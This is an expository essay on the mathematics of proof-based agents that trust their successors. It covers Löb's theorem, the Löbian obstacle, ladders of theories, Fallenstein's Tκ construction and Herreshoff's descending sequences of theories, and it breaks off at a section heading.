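# Parametric Polymorphism and the Procrastination Paradox in Agents That Trust Their Successors

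## Proof, truth and the limits of self-trust

Parametric polymorphism and the procrastination paradox belong to the study of agents that act only on mathematical proofs. Parametric polymorphism is a method by which such an agent can come to trust a successor like itself. The procrastination paradox is a way a chain of trusting agents can fail, because each leaves the task to a later one. Both concern when an agent may hand over its goal to a successor that reasons faster or better, whether the agent builds that successor separately or rewrites its own program. The agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will think of, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor.

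Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated the question mathematically at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined their answers. Yudkowsky explained the choice of proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced their draft paper. If a system rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining its goal, the probability that the goal is ruined is about 63%. Testing on samples leaves some of this risk at every rewrite. With proof, the thousandth rewrite is as safe as the first if the axioms are true. Rewriting also takes place, at least in the early stages, inside a computer chip, which is deterministic enough for proofs to apply.

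The same post concedes that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and defends it by comparing it to chess. A recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who cannot give even that recipe is confused about the game. One reader objected in the comments that AI could take so many unrelated forms that work on any single model has a tiny chance of mattering. The reply was that a first formalisation, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it cannot do. This modest defence fits the results, which concern an idealised reasoner and what it must give up for a certain kind of trust.

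Agents are usually said to "tile" when they approve successors built like themselves, which approve their own successors in turn. In a later project description, *seeking collaborators*, a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. The predecessor and successor are usually the same agent at two times, but the description also allows for the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

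### Theories and what they prove

A theory here is a set of axioms whose consequences a computer can list, reaching each one eventually. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), and every theory below is at least as strong. PA has axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Induction is a schema, with one axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of them. PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation, and it proves by induction that 0 + x = x for every x.

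Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can code strings. Any mechanical coding will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out. Given such a coding, a computer can check whether a number p codes a correct proof of φ. The formula □φ abbreviates "some number codes a proof of φ in the theory under discussion", so it is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, though a very long one. When the theory is PA, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true and provable in PA.

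The sentence □φ is Σ1, which means it has the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Another Σ1 sentence is "There is an odd number that equals the sum of its proper divisors", and nobody knows whether it is true. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Every true Σ1 sentence has a proof in PA, because one can write down the number and carry out the check. A true Π1 sentence may have no proof in PA, because checking numbers one by one never finishes.

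A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the theory's consistency. It is a Π1 sentence, stating that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1. A theory is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is not true, but a consistent theory need not be sound.

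Soundness is harder to express than consistency. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so no single sentence can state that everything a theory proves is true. It takes a schema, the soundness schema:

□φ → φ, one axiom for each formula φ.

One instance of PA's soundness schema is "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Another, with ⊥ for φ, is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the consistency of PA. If φ contains a variable, the axiom is "for every n, if the theory proves φ(n), then φ(n)". From here on, one theory *trusts* another when it proves every instance of the other's soundness schema.

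### What a theory cannot prove about itself

It would be convenient if a good theory trusted itself. Every instance of the soundness schema for PA is true, if PA is sound, and few mathematicians doubt that it is. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem already blocks the instance for ⊥:

*If a theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.*

The theorem applies only to proofs inside the theory itself. A convincing argument can still come from outside, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA. He used a principle of induction that PA cannot prove, which runs along infinite ordinals, the numbers that continue the counting sequence past all the finite ones.

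Gödel's theorem also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, namely PA plus the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". If this theory were inconsistent, PA could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The theory is therefore consistent if PA is, but it is unsound because the new axiom is false. It is also ω-inconsistent, which means that it proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that the number lacks it. Here the property is coding a PA proof of 0 = 1. The new axiom implies that some number has this property, but the theory can prove that any particular number lacks it by checking that number.

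Such a theory can avoid contradiction because all its axioms, including the false one, hold in a nonstandard model of arithmetic. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and every consistent theory has one. The standard model of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also satisfies the axioms of arithmetic, but it contains extra elements larger than every ordinary number. The theory with the false axiom has only nonstandard models, and in each of them the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of the extra elements, so it doesn't correspond to any string that anyone could write down.

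PA has nonstandard models alongside the standard one. We can show this by adding a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number is large enough to satisfy all of those. So there is no contradiction, and a model exists in which c exceeds every ordinary number. No list of axioms in PA's language can rule out such elements. The two main answers to the problem of trust are both consistent, but the theory with an unknown number κ is also sound, whichever natural number κ stands for, while Herreshoff's descending theories are unsound.

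### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem rules out one instance of the soundness schema but leaves open whether a theory can prove the others, or at least the useful ones. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, a question that turned out to settle the matter. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is. His paper also contains a more general result, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credited to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

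*Löb's theorem: if a theory proves □φ → φ, where □ stands for provability in that same theory, then it proves φ.*

The other direction is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. So a theory proves its own soundness for exactly the sentences it already proves. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* concludes that PA fails to prove a set of sentences that ought to be true on any ordinary understanding of arithmetic and would greatly raise our confidence in PA.

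The proof is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives it from three conditions on provability and one lemma. For a theory T of the kind considered here:

- (D1) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (D2) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (D3) T proves □φ → □□φ.
- (Diagonal lemma) For any property of formulas that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence L such that T proves L equivalent to "L has the property".

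D1 holds because T can check a proof once it is found. D2 reflects the rule that ψ follows from φ → ψ and φ, and D3 is D1 carried out inside T. Self-reference here comes from the diagonal lemma. The lemma shows that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing, so readings such as "this sentence is provable" are only an aid to intuition.

Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ. Every line below is a theorem of T.

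1. L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma gives such an L; loosely, "if I am provable, then φ".
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). This is D1 applied to one half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). From line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). From line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L. This is D3.
6. □L → □φ. From lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ. From line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
8. L. From line 7 and the other half of line 1.
9. □L. From line 8 by D1.
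10. φ. From lines 7 and 9.

The supposition is used only at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false, in any theory of this kind. Adding the step from "φ has a proof" to "φ" is enough to prove φ, even when φ is 0 = 1.

When φ is ⊥, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, and a theory that proves this also proves ⊥. T can also carry out Löb's argument about itself, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This formalised version first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

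### The agent and its criterion of action

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are simple. A parent, A1, and its offspring, A0, share a goal G: say, that a crate reaches a warehouse intact. There is also a null outcome, ∅, the harmless default result when an agent does nothing, which here means that the crate stays where it is. Each agent looks for proofs in a theory T. It takes an action b only if it has found a proof of the statement

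(the agent does b) → (∅ or G).

This is the criterion of action. It requires a proof that an action either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance, but the action need not be the best one. An agent that finds no such proof does nothing, and ∅ follows.

Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 must first prove that building A0 leads to ∅ or G. A1 may read A0's design to do this, but it must not calculate which route A0 will choose for the crate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this restriction the Vingean principle. The rationale is that a parent that can predict its offspring's every move gains nothing from the offspring's greater intelligence. A1 therefore has to reason about all of A0's possible actions at once, and the natural argument is as follows.

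1. If A0 takes no action, the result is ∅.
2. For every b, if A0 does b, then T proves "A0 does b → (∅ or G)".
3. For every b, if T proves "A0 does b → (∅ or G)", then it is true that A0 does b → (∅ or G).
4. So for every b, if A0 does b, the result is ∅ or G.
5. So building A0 leads to ∅ or G.

Lines 1 and 2 follow from the design, because A1 can verify that A0's motors stay still until a proof checker has accepted a proof of the right form. Lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic. Whether the argument works therefore depends on line 3, which infers that a statement is true from the fact that A0 proved it. That inference is an instance of the soundness schema for T, the same system in which A1 is reasoning.

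By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a particular b only if T already proves "A0 does b → (∅ or G)". For a safe action, A1 must therefore find the proof itself, which is the work it wanted to delegate. Dangerous actions pose a worse problem. Suppose b is tipping the crate into a river. A1 would like to prove that A0 will never find a proof that tipping it in is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that T leaves any sentence unproved would prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem T cannot prove its own consistency. Working in T, A1 therefore cannot rule out that A0 will prove that tipping the crate in is safe and act on the proof.

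A proof-based agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. T may be sound, and a person who accepts T and examines the design from outside can see that A0 is safe. The difficulty arises only because A1 must judge T from within T. It also arises when the successor is A1 itself, rewritten with the same axioms.

Changing the criterion to let an agent take b if it can prove b *acceptable*, where b is acceptable if b is safe or if T proves b acceptable, would permit every action. (The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists.) A1 would no longer need to infer from A0's proof that b is safe, because A0's proof of acceptability makes b acceptable by definition. But the definition also lets T prove "if T proves b acceptable, then b is acceptable" for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every b acceptable, including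 the river, without needing a proof of safety.

Under a more careful variant, action b passes if it is safe, if T proves it safe, if T proves that T proves it safe, and so on, for some finite number k of layers of proof. This does not collapse, but it does not help either, because A0 may prove that some k exists, and A1 then knows only that T proves that some k exists. To get an actual k from this, A1 must again assume that T is sound.

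### A ladder of theories

The simplest solution is to let parent and offspring reason in different theories. T cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a larger theory can include that schema as a set of axioms. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, the axioms added at each stage are true, so every theory in the sequence is sound. An agent reasoning in one of these theories can trust an agent reasoning in the one before it. When A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 in T, line 3 of the argument is an axiom of A1's theory, so A1 can complete the proof.

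An agent that reasons in T+7 can approve an offspring that reasons in T+6, which can approve one that reasons in T+5, and so on, passing the goal down to an agent that reasons in T. The first agent does not have to foresee any of this. Its offspring will build something only on a proof in T+6 that the result is ∅ or G, so the first agent's trust in T+6 covers the whole future of the chain. After seven hand-overs, the eighth agent reasons in T. It can still move the crate, but it cannot approve a successor that reasons in T, and the sequence has no theory below T. Starting at T+1,000,000 would allow a million hand-overs before the same thing happened, and an agent that revised itself a thousand times a second would use them up in under seventeen minutes.

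The descent also makes each successor weaker at mathematics than its parent, even if the parent wanted a better version of itself. Goodstein's theorem is an example. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1; then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1; and carry on. From 3 the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and grows for an immensely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this. PA does prove, for each starting number separately, that the sequence ends, and it even proves that it has all these separate proofs. But it lacks the step from "each case has a proof" to "each case is true", which PA+1 has as an axiom. A parent in PA+1 can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, but an offspring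 it builds in PA cannot.

Using infinite ordinals does not keep the chain of successors from running out. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers, and the theory T+ω contains the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and all the rest. An agent that reasons in T+ω trusts every finite stage but not T+ω itself, so it has to give its offspring a particular finite stage, perhaps T+1,000,000. From then on, only finitely many handovers are possible. An agent in T+ω+1 can first hand over to one in T+ω, which then has to pick a finite stage. From T+ω+ω, the chain can pass through T+ω+1,000 and work its way down to T+ω, where the agent again has to pick a finite stage.

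Larger ordinals allow more hand-overs, but not an endless chain of them. The ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a least member. An endless descending chain would have no least member, so no such chain exists. An agent with an infinite ordinal can put off choosing how many hand-overs remain and can make the number as large as it likes, but the number must be finite. To allow an endless chain, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and their colleagues had to give up theories indexed by a fixed ordinal, either by replacing the ordinal with the unknown number κ or by using a sequence of theories that descends forever.

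## Trusting successors through an unknown number, 2012 to 2013

In a talk on open problems at the 2011 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could completely rewrite itself, repeatedly, without trusting less mathematics after each rewrite. Benja Fallenstein, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, addressed the question in August 2012 in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). The proof in that post contained an error, and four days later Fallenstein published a repaired version, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012). The theory with the unknown number κ comes almost unchanged from the repaired version.

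### A game of doubling stakes

Fallenstein's toy version of the problem is a game against Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one. Quirrell picks a program and shows the player its source code, and the player may take the winnings, double the score and play on, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, Quirrell picks a second program, and the first program makes the choice. If it doubles too, the second program chooses next. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. The player should therefore double only when shown a program that never self-destructs and that doubles only when shown programs of the same kind.

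The game keeps the question of whether a rewrite preserves the original's values but leaves out the comparison between better and worse rewrites. It also has the same problem as the ladder of theories. Even if Quirrell offers programs that move down the ladder only one rung at a time, the doubling stops after a fixed number of rounds.

One way round this is to write a player that recognises its own source code and automatically accepts it. Fallenstein thought this was of little help, because an AI that rewrites itself wants to accept improved versions as well as copies. Wei Dai, another forum contributor, took the technique further than Fallenstein had expected, then asked for a problem that Fallenstein's method could solve and self-recognition could not. Fallenstein could not give one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later objected that a self-recognising program applies one rule to rewriting itself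 and another to everything else, whereas an agent that is part of the world should judge building a successor as it judges any other action.

Fallenstein's own method counts rounds. A program is safe for n steps if a run that starts with it, in which each program accepts the next, cannot end in self-destruction within n rounds. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for 1 step if it never self-destructs, and for 2 if it also never accepts a program that would self-destruct. Fallenstein's player accepts a program if it finds a proof that the program is safe for K steps, where K is a constant that names one natural number, which the axioms leave unspecified. If the theory is sound whichever number K names, then a program with such a proof is safe for any number of steps, so it never leads to self-destruction.

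### A name from programming languages

Löb's theorem is one of several results that rest on self-reference. Mathematicians usually get around such results by replacing one object with a hierarchy, such as the ladder of theories. Fallenstein noticed that several fields do better with a single object that makes sense at many levels of a hierarchy at once.

In Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, every function accepts inputs of one fixed type, and no function can take itself as an input. A more flexible language lets the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, work at many types, so its version at a higher type can take its version at a lower type as input. Similarly, the theory with K is one list of axioms that makes sense for every value of K, and with K = 3 it can trust what it proves with K = 2. Fallenstein called this the parametric polymorphism trick.

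The term "parametric polymorphism" goes back to Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist who lectured on programming languages in Copenhagen in August 1967. The University of Washington's *Strachey (1967)* defines a function as parametrically polymorphic if it works uniformly over a range of types. A function that counts the items in a list is parametrically polymorphic because it uses the same steps to count numbers or names. Polymorphism is "ad hoc" when a function may behave in unrelated ways for each type, like a plus sign that adds numbers but joins pieces of text. Strachey's lectures, *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages*, describe an operation that follows a pointer, a stored memory address, to the object at that address, whatever its type. In Fallenstein's use of the term, the value of K takes the place of the type.

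### The axioms of Tκ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper writes the constant as κ and the theory as Tκ. Take a sound theory T, such as PA, add the name κ to its language, and add these axioms:

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ–1]), one axiom for each formula φ.

Here □ stands for provability in Tκ itself, and φ[κ–1] is φ with every κ replaced by κ–1. In words, if κ is above zero and φ is provable in Tκ, then φ holds with κ lowered by one. For example, if κ is above zero and Tκ proves "this program is safe for κ steps", then the program is safe for κ–1 steps.

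As with the soundness schema, φ may contain a variable. The axiom then covers every value of that variable: if κ > 0, then for every n such that Tκ proves φ(n), φ(n) holds with κ replaced by κ − 1. Fallenstein's first draft of the repaired theory did not allow variables, which blocked the proof about the game because the player has to reason at once about every program it might accept.

The axioms of Tκ refer to Tκ without making the definition circular, because they do so only through a program that lists the theory's theorems. A program can refer to its own text by the method behind the diagonal lemma.

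The formula □φ never contains κ, even when φ does. It is a statement about φ as a string of symbols, which it identifies by a code number. The symbol κ may occur in that string, as a word may occur inside a quotation, but whether the string has a proof does not depend on what κ stands for. Fallenstein blamed the error in the first post on notation that blurred this difference between using a symbol and quoting it, and much of the second post is about a notation that keeps the two separate.

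### Where Löb's argument stops

If φ does not mention κ, then lowering κ does not change φ, and the axiom becomes κ > 0 → (□φ → φ). Without the condition κ > 0, this would be part of the soundness schema for Tκ, and by Löb's theorem Tκ would prove φ, whether or not φ is true. Herreshoff noticed this problem while reading Fallenstein's earlier attempt, and asked why, since 0 = 1 contains no K, the theory doesn't prove that 0 = 1 holds if it is provable, and therefore prove 0 = 1. Fallenstein replied that the theory cannot prove K > 0, so it cannot remove the condition.

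The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 9 in Tκ because of the condition κ > 0. Lines 1 to 6 are valid in Tκ, as in any other theory, and give □L → □φ, where L is equivalent to □L → φ. Line 7 uses the step from □φ to φ, which is available in Tκ only if κ > 0. Line 7 therefore becomes κ > 0 → (□L → φ), and line 8 becomes κ > 0 → L. Line 9 requires a proof of L, but the earlier lines give only a proof of κ > 0 → L.

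Löb's theorem still does not apply when the condition is moved inside the sentence. Let ψ be the sentence "if κ > 0, then 0 = 1". The theorem would apply only if Tκ proved □ψ → ψ. But the axiom for ψ lowers κ by one each time it is used, including inside ψ, so from □ψ, Tκ can derive only "if κ > 1, then 0 = 1". This is weaker than ψ because it does not cover the case κ = 1.

A reader of the second post objected that if K may be any number, it can be replaced with 15. PA proves 15 > 0, so the condition K > 0 can be dropped, and for sentences without K the dangerous schema seems to return. Fallenstein answered that the substitution produces a new theory. Its axioms have the form "if the *old* theory proves φ, then φ", because 15 replaces K where the axioms use K directly, but not inside the quoted theory. The new theory trusts the old one but not itself, just as PA+1 trusts PA.

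### Why the theory is sound

Tκ would be of little use if it were inconsistent for some other reason. Fallenstein proved by induction on n that, for every natural number n, all the axioms of Tκ are true of the ordinary natural numbers when κ stands for n. This result implies that Tκ is consistent, and is stronger than consistency alone.

The axioms of T remain true, because T is sound and κ is only another name for an ordinary number. For n = 0, κ is 0, and each added axiom begins with the false condition 0 > 0. The axiom is therefore true whatever follows, and it provides no trust in any theory.

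Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ stands for n, and let κ stand for n + 1. Since κ > 0, each axiom reduces to the statement that if φ is provable in Tκ, then φ[κ–1] is true. Take any φ for which □φ is true.

1. There is an actual proof of φ in Tκ. The formula □φ does not contain κ, so raising κ from n to n + 1 has not affected it. And since we are dealing with ordinary numbers, the number that codes the proof corresponds to a finite string that someone could write down.
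2. φ is true when κ stands for n. By supposition all the axioms are true under that reading, and logical deduction leads from true axioms only to true conclusions.
3. φ[κ–1] is true when κ stands for n + 1, because κ–1 then stands for n. It makes the same claim as φ did in the previous step.

So the axiom is true when κ stands for n + 1. If φ contains a variable, the same three steps apply to each value of the variable, since every ordinary number has a numeral that can replace the variable.

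For example, the added axioms are true with κ = 1 because the theorems of Tκ are true with κ = 0, and they are true with κ = 2 because the theorems are true with κ = 1. The proof never assumes that the theorems are true for a value of κ in order to show that they are true for that same value. It has to be carried out outside Tκ, because the induction is over the truth of all formulas, which no formula of arithmetic can express, and because the result implies that Tκ is consistent.

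Soundness also implies that Tκ cannot prove any sentence about the size of κ that is false for some number. For example, it cannot prove κ > 0, which is false when κ stands for 0, or κ < 1,000, which is false when κ stands for 1,000.

In reply to a comment, Fallenstein pointed out that if a sentence does not mention κ, Tκ proves it only if PA does (taking T to be PA). Replacing κ with 0 in every line of a Tκ proof turns each added axiom into a statement that begins "if 0 > 0", which PA proves, so the result is a proof in PA. Tκ therefore adds conditional trust but no new theorems of ordinary arithmetic, such as Goodstein's theorem. A successor that also reasons in Tκ has the same axioms as its parent, unlike a successor one rung down the ladder. However, MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) includes a note by Fallenstein on a version of the method in which mathematical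 strength does decrease.

### From the game to agents in general

In the game, Fallenstein's player searches the first 3^^^3 theorems of the theory for a proof that Quirrell's program is safe for K steps. (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing over seven trillion 3s.) Importantly, the player accepts itself, using a short proof that does not simulate that search.

The player can read in its own source code that it accepts a program p only if the theory proves that p is safe for K steps. If K > 0, the axiom for that formula implies that any program the player accepts is safe for K–1 steps. The player never self-destructs, and accepting a program takes one round, so the player is safe for K steps. If K = 0, there is nothing to prove. The theory therefore proves that the player is safe for K steps, which is what the player requires of a program before accepting it.

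Fallenstein wrote that the proof relied on the game's division into rounds more than seemed elegant, and that it was unclear whether the idea would work for an agent that weighs the expected value of its actions. Fallenstein also acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff might have already tried the trick and found that it did not reach the core of the problem. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (March 2013), Yudkowsky announced another approach, by Paul Christiano, which used probabilities in place of proofs. He referred readers to Fallenstein's post for a description of the problem and for what he called a different angle of attack.

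Meanwhile, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had been refining their own work with Christiano and Mihaly Barasz at the November 2012 workshop. MIRI (2013) added eight participants, including Fallenstein, for the first part of the next workshop, which ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. There the group recast the idea for agents with a single criterion of action. In the game, accepting a program is a special move with its own rule, whereas an agent in the recast version builds a successor, just as it moves a crate, because it has proved that the action is acceptable.

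### Trust up to a deadline

The recast version counts ticks of a clock instead of rounds. An agent that acts at tick t has to prove that nothing goes wrong through tick t + κ. In the example of the crate, suppose that the goal is to keep the crate undamaged, wherever it goes. The criterion of action for doing b at tick t becomes:

(the agent does b at tick t) → (the crate is undamaged through tick t + κ).

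The goal here is a state to preserve, which leaves open whether such an agent would ever finish a task it could put off.

Suppose A1 considers building A0 at tick t. A0 uses the same theory Tκ and the same criterion, and for simplicity it acts only once, at some later tick s. A1 can find a proof like the following, which simplifies the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper.

1. If A0 never acts, the crate stays where it is, undamaged.
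2. For every action b and every tick s after t, if A0 does b at s, then Tκ proves "A0 does b at s → the crate is undamaged through tick s + κ".
3. If κ > 0, then for every b and s, if Tκ proves that sentence, it is true that A0 does b at s → the crate is undamaged through tick s + κ – 1.
4. So if κ > 0 and A0 does b at s, the crate is undamaged through tick s + κ – 1.
5. Since s is at least t + 1, s + κ – 1 is at least t + κ.
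6. If κ = 0, the deadline is tick t itself. A0 has not acted by then, so A1 need only check that the building work does not damage the crate at that tick.
7. So if A1 builds A0 at tick t, the crate is undamaged through tick t + κ.

The last line meets the criterion of action, so A1 may build A0. Line 3 replaces the inference that Löb's theorem blocked. A1 can use line 3, even though both agents reason in Tκ, because it is an axiom of that theory.

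The method works because of the arithmetic in line 5. A1 has to lower κ by one when it relies on A0's proof, which would move the deadline one tick earlier. But A0 acts at least one tick after A1, so A0's deadline is at least one tick later. The two shifts cancel, so A1's deadline stays at t + κ. If A0 waits longer before acting, A1's conclusion extends past that deadline.

A1 does not need to know which action A0 will choose, since lines 2 to 4 apply to every action. A0 also does not have to be an exact copy of A1. It may search for proofs faster or in a better order, as long as it acts only on proofs in Tκ that meet the criterion. A0 can use the same argument to build its own successor.

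#### Three generations with κ = 2

Suppose A2 builds A1 at tick 0, A1 builds A0 at tick 1, and A0 moves the crate at tick 2. All three reason in Tκ without knowing the value of κ. From outside, we interpret κ as 2 and check what A2's proof then means.

A2 has proved that building A1 leaves the crate undamaged through tick 0 + κ, which is tick 2. It relied on A1 having proved its own action safe through tick 1 + κ, and it lowered κ by one. So A1's conclusion has to be true with κ = 1, which again covers the ticks up to 2. A1 relied on A0 in the same way, so A0's conclusion, that moving the crate at tick 2 is safe through tick 2 + κ, has to be true with κ = 0.

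| Agent and action | Tick of the action | Value of κ at which the proof has to be true | Last tick the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 builds A1 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A1 builds A0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A0 moves the crate | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

At κ = 0 the added axioms have no effect, so A0's proof must rely on T alone, and the whole chain depends on the soundness of T. If A0 built another agent instead of moving the crate, that agent would act at tick 3, which is past the deadline, so we couldn't learn what happens by letting κ stand for 2. But A2's proof is the same string of symbols whatever κ stands for, and its conclusion is true for every value, so we can let κ stand for 3, or for 3 million. For any future tick, some value of κ puts the deadline after it, so the crate is never damaged, however many generations follow.

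### What the agent may not be told

We draw that last conclusion ourselves, because the agent's own proofs never get as far as "undamaged at every tick". This made Yudkowsky and Herreshoff uneasy, since an agent with this criterion reasons as if its future were finite and considers only whether things go well up to some deadline.

Suppose that A1 could place the crate on a ledge that will give way exactly 1,000 ticks later. If κ = 1,000, the statement "the crate is undamaged through tick t + κ" is false. Tκ is sound for every value of κ, so it does not prove the statement, and A1 doesn't put the crate on the ledge. Now add the axiom κ < 1,000. The theory is still sound for every value from 0 to 999, by the same induction as before, but A1 can now prove that the ledge holds until the deadline, and it may put the crate there. A1's criterion doesn't cover ticks after the deadline, so A1 avoided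 the ledge in the first case because its theory didn't specify when the deadline was.

Giving both parent and offspring the axiom κ > 0 would be worse. If the □ in their axioms referred to the enlarged theory, that theory would prove, for every sentence without κ, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then be inconsistent. Fallenstein pointed out that one can safely add an axiom such as K = 12 if □ still refers to the old theory. An agent with this addition knows that the old theory is consistent and can trust offspring that reason in it. But it can't approve offspring that also have the addition, so, as with the ladder, the offspring must use a weaker theory than their parent.

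The designers cannot safely tell the agent something more neutral, that κ means "any number", even though this is why they believe the theory. If they did, the agent could take anything it had proved about κ and conclude the same about every number. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ does not prove 0 = 1", which is the added axiom for 0 = 1. If the agent could substitute 1 for κ within the theory, it could remove the condition. The theory, with this rule included, would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot use the generality of κ when it decides whether to trust a successor, although the designers can use it in their argument for trusting the agent.

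Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought this an odd state of mind for a rational agent. The agent's willingness to build anything depends on its beliefs about a particular number, yet it could not find out what the number is, and learning the truth about the number's role would ruin its reasoning. It is hard to say what the agent would think κ is. The paper offers Tκ to show that sound theories with this kind of trust exist, not as beliefs that anyone should give a real agent. I agree with them that the mathematics shows this.

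Their paper also mentions the logician Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, which prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem does not cover them because they are weaker than PA. They can express that 6 is 2 times 3, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Repeated multiplication soon yields very large numbers, and Gödel's argument needs such numbers to code proofs about proofs.

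Willard's systems and Tκ both allow a form of self-trust, but each leaves unproved something its designers believe. An agent that reasoned in one of Willard's systems would give up a basic fact of arithmetic, that products always exist. Tκ keeps everything PA proves, but it does not prove that κ is above zero, which means that at least one more step of trust remains. A1 needs more than consistency to trust A0. It needs the instances of the soundness schema about what A0 does with the crate, and Tκ supplies those if κ is above zero.

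## An endless sequence of theories, each trusting the next, 2013

The ladder of theories has a lowest theory, so an agent can go down it only a finite number of steps. Marcello Herreshoff, working independently of Fallenstein, looked for a sequence that is numbered from the top and has no lowest theory. Its first theory, T–0, trusts T–1, which trusts T–2, and so on without end. An agent using T–0 could build a successor using T–1, and no agent would have to be the last.

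### The plain sequence

The obvious way to define such a sequence is to let T–n be T together with the soundness schema for T–(n+1):

□φ → φ, one axiom for each formula φ, where □ stands for provability in T–(n+1).

These theories can be defined even though each definition refers to the next theory, without end. A single program lists the axioms of all of them. Given the number n, it prints the axioms of T and then the sentences of the form above, which mention the program's own output for n + 1. This is possible because a program can refer to its own text, as in the definition of Tκ, but the resulting theories are all inconsistent.

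To see why, take any proof in T–0 and raise every index by one, including those inside quoted formulas, so that T–1 becomes T–2, T–2 becomes T–3 and so on.

1. The proof uses axioms of T and axioms of the form "if T–1 proves φ, then φ". Raising the indices turns the latter into "if T–2 proves φ, then φ" (with the indices in φ raised too), which are axioms of T–1. So the result is a proof in T–1.
2. The sentence 0 = 1 contains no index. A proof of 0 = 1 in T–0 therefore becomes a proof of 0 = 1 in T–1.
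3. The translation is mechanical, so T–0 can prove that it works: if T–0 proves 0 = 1, then T–1 proves 0 = 1.
4. T–0 has the axiom "if T–1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
5. So T–0 proves "if T–0 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T–0 is inconsistent.

This argument does not apply to the finite ladder. We can try to turn a proof in T+7 into a proof in T+6 by lowering every index, but this fails if the proof uses an axiom that trusts T itself, because the ladder has no theory below T. The translation never fails in the plain sequence because there is always a next theory.

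The translation needs some care where an index also serves as an ordinary number, because 1 is odd and 2 is not, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the translation. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a general theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay: if every theory in a computable sequence is consistent and extends PA, then PA does not prove, in a single statement about all n, that each theory proves the next one consistent. PA does prove this about the plain sequence.

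### A condition on each axiom

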